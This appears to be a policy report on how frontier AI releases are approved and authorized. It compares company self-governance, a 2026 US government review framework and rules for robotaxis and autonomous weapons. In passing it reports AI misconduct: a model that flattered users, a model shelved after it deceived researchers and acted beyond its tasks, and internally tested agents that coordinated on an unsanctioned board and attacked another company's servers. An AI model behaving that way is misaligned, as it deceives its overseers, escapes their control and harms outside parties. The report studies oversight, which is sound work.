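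In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had limited internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. The company will also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This amounts to a separate decision on internal deployment, but management made it voluntarily and can choose differently next time.

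### A joint board that Microsoft bypassed

OpenAI once shared release decisions with Microsoft, its largest investor. The two companies set up a Deployment Safety Board to review new models before either deployed them. Microsoft built products on OpenAI's models, so in principle the board brought together people who knew a model's design and people who would operate it.

In June 2024, the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early, unreleased form of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article was published, it confirmed that they had, and that the board had approved the tests only afterwards.

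According to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nobody told the company's directors about the skipped review, and one learned of it from an employee in a hallway. The book also says Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of the three. These events contributed to the directors' distrust of Altman before they dismissed him in November 2023. He soon returned, and a law firm's review for OpenAI later concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

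Microsoft seems to have regarded the Indian trial as a small experiment, but members of the public were using the model. The joint board could do nothing about a launch that one partner had not brought to it. It needed some technical control over access to the model, so that Microsoft could not start the trial until the board agreed.

### GPT-4o: released, then withdrawn within days

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

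Before the launch, the update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so they had no measurements to support their impression. The company released the update based on the favorable test and trial results, and later called this "the wrong call". One probable cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded answers that pleased people. The trial users' approval was poor evidence of safety because the flaw was partly that the model had become too good at winning approval.

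OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It also promised to block launches over behavior problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the measurements looked good. That policy would have given the testers' unease more weight, but the people who want to launch a model still decide whether such concerns are serious enough to block it.

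OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly because it ran the model on its own servers. This is an advantage over spaceflight, where nobody can recall a capsule in orbit. But a developer that has let people download a model's weights cannot get them back. Even a hosted model can be hard to remove once customers are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for commercial reasons in August 2025, protests led it to restore GPT-4o to paying customers within days.

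### Astra: one Critical model released, another shelved

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. Its Preparedness Framework did not yet specify which safeguards a Critical model needed, and called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified them. Later that month, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework.

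On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI described the safeguards it had prepared for the release, still referring to the April 2025 framework. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

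The release did not break OpenAI's rules. A Critical rating describes what a model could do, and the framework allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The weakness is that OpenAI had to decide what counted as adequate protection for a Critical model while one was waiting to launch, and then judged whether it had met its own standard. The rating was confirmed only 25 days after the first warning. NASA, by contrast, agrees on its requirements before the detailed design exists, so nobody can tailor them to a finished spacecraft. OpenAI's safeguards may well have been strong, but the process gave outsiders little reason to be confident of that.

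OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the model promised a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model, which Ray reported "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Reuters attributed the explanation to Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, who said the model had fallen short in alignment tests.

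OpenAI's decision to block the launch of GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that a developer can refuse to release its own product. The model failed because of how it behaved, whereas the framework's main thresholds concern what a model can do in biology, cyberattacks or AI research. Those thresholds did not clearly require OpenAI to block the launch, but the company had promised after GPT-4o to treat a model's behavior as a possible reason to do so.

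Refusal was also easier than it might have been. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier, so OpenAI had a strong product to offer while it tried again, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Similarly, NASA could reject Starliner in 2024 because a Dragon was available. Refusal would be harder if a model failed while a competitor was ahead.

### The case for keeping both decisions in-house

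The companies' strongest argument is that their staff know the model best. Outsiders have often seen much less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report using only the company's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The review appeared on October 20, about two months after the report.

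The second argument for in-house control is speed. OpenAI disclosed its concern about Astra within a day of reaching it, and it replaced the flawed GPT-4o in about the same time. But speed is a much stronger reason to let a company withdraw a model on its own than to let it release one. A company that acts alone to stop something dangerous usually causes inconvenience at worst. Delaying a launch by a few weeks usually costs money and customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both showed in 2026 that they can bear such delays.

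In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds the moral argument that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry by example. He points to occasions on which Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead, including the pause it announced in November. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. It allowed six more weeks, with a further delay possible if it was not satisfied by January. No policy required the pause, and the executives who ordered it will judge whether the classifiers have improved enough to end it.

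Anthropic does not defend the present arrangement as permanent. Its policy describes governance by third parties, who would decide which safety arguments are adequate, as probably the best way to carry out the policy's recommendations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for government to be able to block dangerous deployments but warns against overly broad regulatory power. The company objects to restricting itself alone, and a rule that also bound its competitors would largely resolve that objection.

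### The critics and the staff who left

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from former employees, who had the inside knowledge that the companies cite. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon believed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

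Robinson's job makes the complaint harder to dismiss. Robinson was in charge of writing the safety reports that executives depend on when they decide on a release, and had lost confidence in the company. Still, resignations do not prove that any particular release was wrong, and people who leave in protest are not a random sample of the staff.

The companies can also reorganize the teams that test their models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Either way, OpenAI could lawfully have disbanded the team, whereas NASA's program managers cannot abolish the engineering departments that check their work.

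Both companies have begun to give outside organizations internal access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The terms include a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a way to resolve disputes. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access".

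These evaluators could weaken the argument from knowledge, since they will see much of what the staff see without needing the product to succeed. But they only assess risk, and the executives still decide whether to accept it. METR also works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if it tends to miss some kind of risk, both companies will probably miss it too.

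## Government review before the most capable models are released

Outside evaluators can advise AI company executives but can't overrule them. In 2026, the US government began to apply stronger pressure. It persuaded OpenAI to delay the full release of one model and forced Anthropic to withdraw two, although no federal law requires a license for a frontier model.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

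President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order gave a group of agencies, including the National Security Agency, 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

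1. It asks the government whether a model under development counts as covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage, so the public release could follow the partner release within days or much later.

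The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to deceive its users, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy from making AI systems follow human values to protecting against threats such as cyberattacks.

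Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot cite that part as authority for such a requirement, but the section does not ban licensing, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

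### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On June 12, Commerce sent Anthropic the export-control directive that led the company to shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the government's rules, alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Fortune reported that the directive's ban on access by foreign nationals covered the company's non-citizen employees.

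The government did not publish the directive or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but it had never used export controls this broadly against an AI model.

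Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a reported jailbreak. According to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), it considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models, and called the order a possible "misunderstanding". Anthropic and the government disagreed about the safeguard, and no established procedure required them to compare evidence before the government acted. Export controls were also a poor fit, because a jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners.

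Anthropic first restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of partners that government agencies had designated, without publishing their names or the selection criteria. On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice quoted by Willison (2026).

By then, the government had intervened in a second release, this time before launch. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. An unnamed source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model.

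OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on June 26. It said publicly that the government had requested the limited release and that it had told officials which partners were participating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing group within the Commerce Department, then examined the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the company had a "green light" for a broad launch. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the public rollout would begin on July 9, 13 days after the preview.

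### A license or a request?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. What happened to Anthropic gives other companies a reason not to refuse.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the lifting of the GPT-5.6 restrictions, includes a statement from a White House official disputing the phrase "green light": "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies."

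The official was probably right about the law, at least for GPT-5.6. The order did not require OpenAI to get a permit, and nobody has identified another law that did. But an AI company would find it hard to treat a White House request as optional two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's products off the market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", but the company went along with it.

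The export controls may be only part of the explanation. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the directive to Anthropic. A company might also accept a short delay because it shares officials' concern or wants their goodwill. The best test would be a case in which a developer declined a request and released its model anyway, but none is publicly known.

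A licensing law normally includes protections that these companies lacked, such as criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank and strong critic of Trump, still accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. It calls two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to address these issues.

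### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classified the tests but not the framework. When Axios pointed out that the framework was unclassified, an official replied that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

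Most of what is known comes from unnamed sources in the press. People briefed on White House meetings of August 4 told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models (whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which of its employees could use them, and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

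Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that these models did not yet match the best American products. That suggests fewer of them will reach the threshold, but it does not justify exempting one that does. A check before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

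The secrecy drew opposition from the left and the right. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were large. A smaller developer could spend months on a model without knowing what the government would ask of it.

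Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on democratic institutions, sued four agencies on September 1 to obtain the text, the list of participants and the legal basis. The administration reached an agreement with the group that month. Around the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had since declined to hand over key documents.

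The White House added a second voluntary arrangement at the end of September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review reports on those controls. Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that there was no enforcement mechanism. Trump, who coined the phrase "morally binding", continued to oppose federal legislation.

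The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. The administration does not appear to have released the framework since, so in December 2026 outsiders still rely on leaks and company statements to learn how the government reviews a new model.

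### Who decides what

The developer approves the design internally. The government then influences the operational authorization, meaning who may use the model and when, based partly on its own tests. Because the developer does not employ the reviewers, this is the widest separation between the two decisions for any frontier model in the United States so far.

Some of the reported details are sensible. Testing a nearly finished version makes it less likely that the public will receive a different configuration from the one the government examined. OpenAI's experts in Washington could explain the model to people who had not built it, which addresses the loss of knowledge that separation can cause.

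Nobody in the government signs anything. According to Axios, officials from various parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge, and the White House insists that the review grants no permission. So no official accepts the residual risk by name. If a reviewed model later caused serious harm, the company could point to the government's tests, and the government could reply that it had never approved the release. NASA's flight readiness certificate exists partly to prevent such a dispute.

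The review also starts too late to cover internal deployment. In July 2026, AI models OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in the attack. A 30-day review before an outside release might not have covered those models in time, and it would not cover a model that a company used only in-house.

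A government reviewer can be independent of the developer and still have a stake in the outcome. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in the testing program. The NSA is also a likely user of these models, since a presidential memorandum of June 5 calls for making the most advanced ones broadly available to national security staff. It could have its own reasons to want a model finished quickly or to get access before anyone else. The government's relations with the companies may also matter. Just Security notes that the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in February led some people to suspect that Commerce had singled out the company.

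Participation is voluntary, so the government sees only what developers choose to submit. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major companies decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### Setting the standard and applying it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The people best placed to notice a badly chosen threshold are the ones who chose it, and no outside expert can check their work.

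The order is ambiguous on this point. It has the agencies determine the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. That phrase could refer to the threshold alone, but the federation's reading is plausible because developers approach "the Federal Government" to find out whether a model is covered, and the order gives no other official the final decision.

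If the government wrongly decided that a model wasn't covered, the model would skip the 30-day review without being directly approved. The mistake might stay hidden, because the government would have no later test results to compare with its first judgment.

The federation proposes that federally funded research and development centers assess the models. These are nonprofit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their outside work is restricted. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for selecting trusted partners based on what each organization does.

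This approach is modeled on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which covers cloud computing services used by US agencies. An independent assessor tests a service against standard security requirements, and an agency official then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agency may use the service. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each remains responsible for its own use. FedRAMP therefore comes close to separating one design assessment from many operational authorizations.

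Under the same approach, assessors could examine an AI model once, and a hospital system and a power company could then each decide whether to connect it to their own networks. The federation's proposal is more modest, covering the classified assessment and access for trusted partners. It would not give anyone new authority over a public release.

The proposed assessors would be independent of the developers but less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The federation wants that department to designate the assessors, and it names centers that already work for the department. A center that depends on the department for future contracts might hesitate to tell one of its agencies that a threshold was wrong. An assessor with a different sponsor, such as the Energy Department, would be a better check. The federation acknowledges that another layer of review would take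 time and money, and an outside assessor would have at most 30 days to do its work.

### Verification bodies, drug-style approval and staged licenses

Other proposals go further than the federation's. The table compares them with current practice.

| Arrangement | Who judges the design | Who decides on use | What could make a company stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US practice in 2026 | The developer, with government tests of some models | The developer, under government pressure | Export controls |
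| Independent verification organizations | A private body that the state has approved | The developer | Loss of legal protection |
| Drug-style approval | A regulator, using the company's trial results | Users, guided by approved limits | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |
| Staged licenses | A regulator, before training | A regulator, before new applications | Refusal or loss of a license |

An independent verification organization is a private body that a government authorizes to check AI developers. California's Senate Bill 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed this model but called them "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would approve these organizations, and developers could volunteer for certification. A certified developer would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries or property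 damage. A model that stopped meeting the organization's requirements would lose its certification.

Legal protection is a stronger incentive than a morally binding promise, and private bodies can often hire experts faster than a government can. But developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Unless the state checked the verifiers' work and removed the lenient ones, developers could shop around for favorable reviews, as banks that created mortgage securities could for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The proposal also barely addresses operational authorization, since an uncertified developer could still release its model and accept the legal risk.

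Drug regulation lets the government veto new drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examined whether this approach would suit frontier models in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a product must go through a minimum of experiments and the government decides whether to license it based at least partly on the results.

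A drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people. It can generally begin after 30 days unless the agency orders it to wait. The company later applies for permission to sell the drug, and the FDA approves a label describing the intended uses and known risks. A doctor then decides whether to prescribe it to a particular patient, and may do so for a use not on the label. The FDA's decision resembles design approval, and the doctor's resembles operational authorization.

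Carpenter and Ezell identify several reasons why simply copying this system would work badly for frontier AI. The product is hard to define, because a model can change after approval in ways that a pill cannot. Regulators may not know which dangers to test for, let alone how likely they are. Risks can also spread, so an accident during testing may cause harm outside the test. Finally, because many companies and users shape what an AI system does, it is hard to hold one applicant responsible for everything.

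They do not rule out approval regulation, but suggest that governments first learn from other forms of AI regulation and improve their tests. Their concern about spreading risks is also a reason to begin oversight before a model is finished, because a regulator that waits for the final product may act too late.

Staged licensing is one way to separate design approval from operational authorization. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose separate licenses for training powerful models, for operating large computing facilities and for new applications of an approved model. The application license is the closest to operational authorization. It would prevent a company from treating permission to build a model as permission to use it for anything. But a general-purpose model has so many uses that a regulator would have to license broad categories of use or concentrate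 on the few uses with the worst possible consequences.

US regulators traditionally required a construction permit before a company built a nuclear reactor and an operating license before it ran one. A company could spend billions of dollars on a plant without knowing whether it would be allowed to operate. In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined license, which settles most questions before construction begins. The company still cannot load fuel until the commission finds that the finished plant meets the agreed criteria. The combined license keeps a separate check of the actual reactor while reducing the risk that regulators will change their minds about the design. AI developers could reasonably ask for the same certainty.

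### Does prior approval cost more than it protects?

Critics of pre-approval argue that it would slow useful products without making anyone safer. The economist Sam Peltzman made an influential version of this argument about medicines in 1973. After Congress began in 1962 to require proof that new drugs worked, the number reaching the US market each year fell by more than half, and Peltzman found little evidence that the remaining drugs were more effective. But the number of new drugs also fell in other countries over the same period, so the law probably explains only part of the decline.

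In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that falling costs would put powerful models within reach of people who ignored the rules. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect many people. They preferred to strengthen defenses against misuse. Their first point could apply to the US framework, which exempts open models. If an open model catches up with the leading closed ones, reviewing only the closed ones will do little to keep the capability from attackers.

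Delaying a release can reduce safety. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes OpenAI's complaint that the limited preview of GPT-5.6 "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". A hospital without access, for example, cannot use the model to find weaknesses in its network. Early access for trusted partners is meant to give defenders a head start, but it helps only the organizations selected, and small ones may be the least likely to be included.

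The delays in 2026 were short, at 13 days for the general release of GPT-5.6 and about 19 for the return of Fable 5. They were worthwhile if the reviews prevented a serious attack, but even short delays were a waste if the reviews found nothing that the companies had missed. Outsiders can't tell whether the delays were justified, because the tests are classified and the framework is unpublished. The government could publish the number of serious flaws that its tests found before the companies did, without describing them.

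The delay will also depend on when reviews take place. If the government tests an early version while development continues, the review may not delay the launch, but the final version could behave differently. Testing a nearly finished model gives more relevant results, but the company may then have to wait with a product ready to sell. Officials have reportedly asked for nearly finished models. That is the better choice for safety, provided developers know the criteria in advance and can expect an answer by a fixed date.

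## Driverless cars, autonomous weapons and the EU AI Act: rules that already divide the decisions

Published rules cover driverless cars, autonomous weapons and many everyday uses of AI, but the US government's framework for reviewing frontier models is still secret. California has the fullest record. Two state agencies there must both give permission before a driverless taxi can carry a paying passenger, and in 2023 both withdrew it from the same company.

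### Two permits for one taxi

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may put autonomous vehicles on public roads. The company tests them with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for a permit to deploy them for public use. Under the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text*, the company cannot deploy a vehicle in the state until the department approves the application. The company must state the roads, speeds, weather and times of day the vehicle can handle, and these become the vehicle's operating limits.

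The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates ride-hailing, decides whether the company may carry passengers in those vehicles and charge fares. It began with two pilot programs in which rides were free, one for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without. CPUC (2020) added two programs that allow fares, both of which require the DMV's deployment permit. According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company applying to run a driverless service must also submit a passenger safety plan.

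The DMV's permit resembles a design approval, and the CPUC's resembles an operational authorization. The match is loose because the DMV also gives permission to operate, and because the company, rather than either agency, checks whether a particular car is fit to drive on a given day.

### Cruise in 2023

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had opposed the expansion, and the fire department had recorded dozens of times driverless cars got in its way. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, voted in favor. He said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed the technology could make roads safer.

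A week later, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed. Having a second agency was useful because the CPUC did not have to reverse a decision it had just made.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, dragging her 20 feet. Every other Cruise taxi could have made the same mistake, so both agencies needed the facts immediately.

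Cruise later acknowledged that before it met officials on October 3, more than 100 employees, including some of those who gave the briefings, knew that its robotaxi had dragged a woman. But Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning* (2024) reports that in its early messages, the company told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her. At the meetings, Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". According to Fortune (2024), connection problems sometimes kept officials from seeing it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

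The agencies found out at different times:

- The DMV maintained that it had seen only part of the video on October 3. In an abridged version of the later investigation, Luu records its complaint that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on October 13.
- The CPUC complained that Cruise had at first withheld the dragging and given it no video, according to InsideEVs. Cruise sent the video more than two weeks after the accident.
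- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, was at one of the October 3 meetings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in the written report it owed the agency after 30 days.

Cruise continued to run driverless taxis with the same flaw for three weeks after the accident. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the CPUC suspended the company's permits too. Cruise recalled the software in November.

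Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found no intentional deception but criticized the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its regulators. Smith points out that General Motors was also a client of the firm, and that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the CPUC, as a judge there had ordered, and later settled with the commission for $112,500. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

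California's two decision-makers had essentially one source of information about the facts of a crash. The DMV learned what Cruise had left out through a conversation with another agency that might not have happened. In this position, the authorizing body and the approving body each need a right to everything the company tells the other.

### Newer rules in California and Britain

In 2023, the California DMV asked Cruise to shrink its fleet. Under rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, the DMV can now impose limits on a company's fleet size and on where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This gives it options between doing nothing and taking every car off the road.

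Companies also have to supply more evidence. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that before deploying a light vehicle, they must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Heavy vehicles require ten times as many. Companies must also submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations. The DMV now judges how a company runs its fleet as well as how it built the cars, so its division of work with the CPUC looks less like a split between design and operation.

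Most of this information, including new reports on system failures and stranded vehicles, still comes from the companies. But Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes one source that they do not control. Since July 1, a police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

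Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates design approval from operational authorization more clearly. The government authorizes a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorized vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which remains responsible for how it drives. If nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, the journey also needs a licensed operator to oversee it and deal with breakdowns and other problems. One company can hold both roles, but it has to qualify for each. A taxi-like service can get a further permit with the consent of the local taxi licensing authority.

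The self-driving entity knows the software, while the operator sees what goes wrong on the road. The Act lets the government require both of them to collect and share data. Giving false safety information or withholding information that the authorities have required is a crime under the Act, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A senior manager nominated by the company can be personally liable. This is a much stronger incentive to disclose that a car dragged a pedestrian than Cruise's staff had in their meetings, but it is untested. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

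### Autonomous weapons: two reviews by nearly the same people

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military makes it available for operational use (fielding).

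| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the actual controls and training |
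| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Results of those tests, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Changes in use | No separate requirement | Monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Two of the three reviewers stay the same, and the official in charge of buying and maintaining weapons replaces the one in charge of research. Mostly the same people therefore examine new evidence in the second review, much as in NASA's flight readiness reviews. One working group supports both reviews, with members from the department's policy, research, acquisition, legal and testing offices and the Joint Staff. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, as saying that the group gathers the information and the senior reviewers make the decision.

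A commander decides whether to use a fielded weapon in a particular place, and neither review authorizes an attack. The directive requires the commander's use of the weapon to be consistent with its design, testing and approval. The fielding review is thus partly a design approval of the finished weapon, and the commander gives the operational authorization.

The commander relies on the service that developed the weapon to convey its limits through training, doctrine and the weapon's controls. The developers, in turn, need reports from the field about new terrain or enemy countermeasures, but there is some reason to doubt that they will get them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of officials working on ten military AI projects. Officials on three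 of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. But the auditors were checking against a looser set of principles than the directive, and not all the projects were weapons.

Many weapons need no senior review, including those that attack only targets a person has selected and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures put it outside the earlier approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notifying Congress of these waivers.

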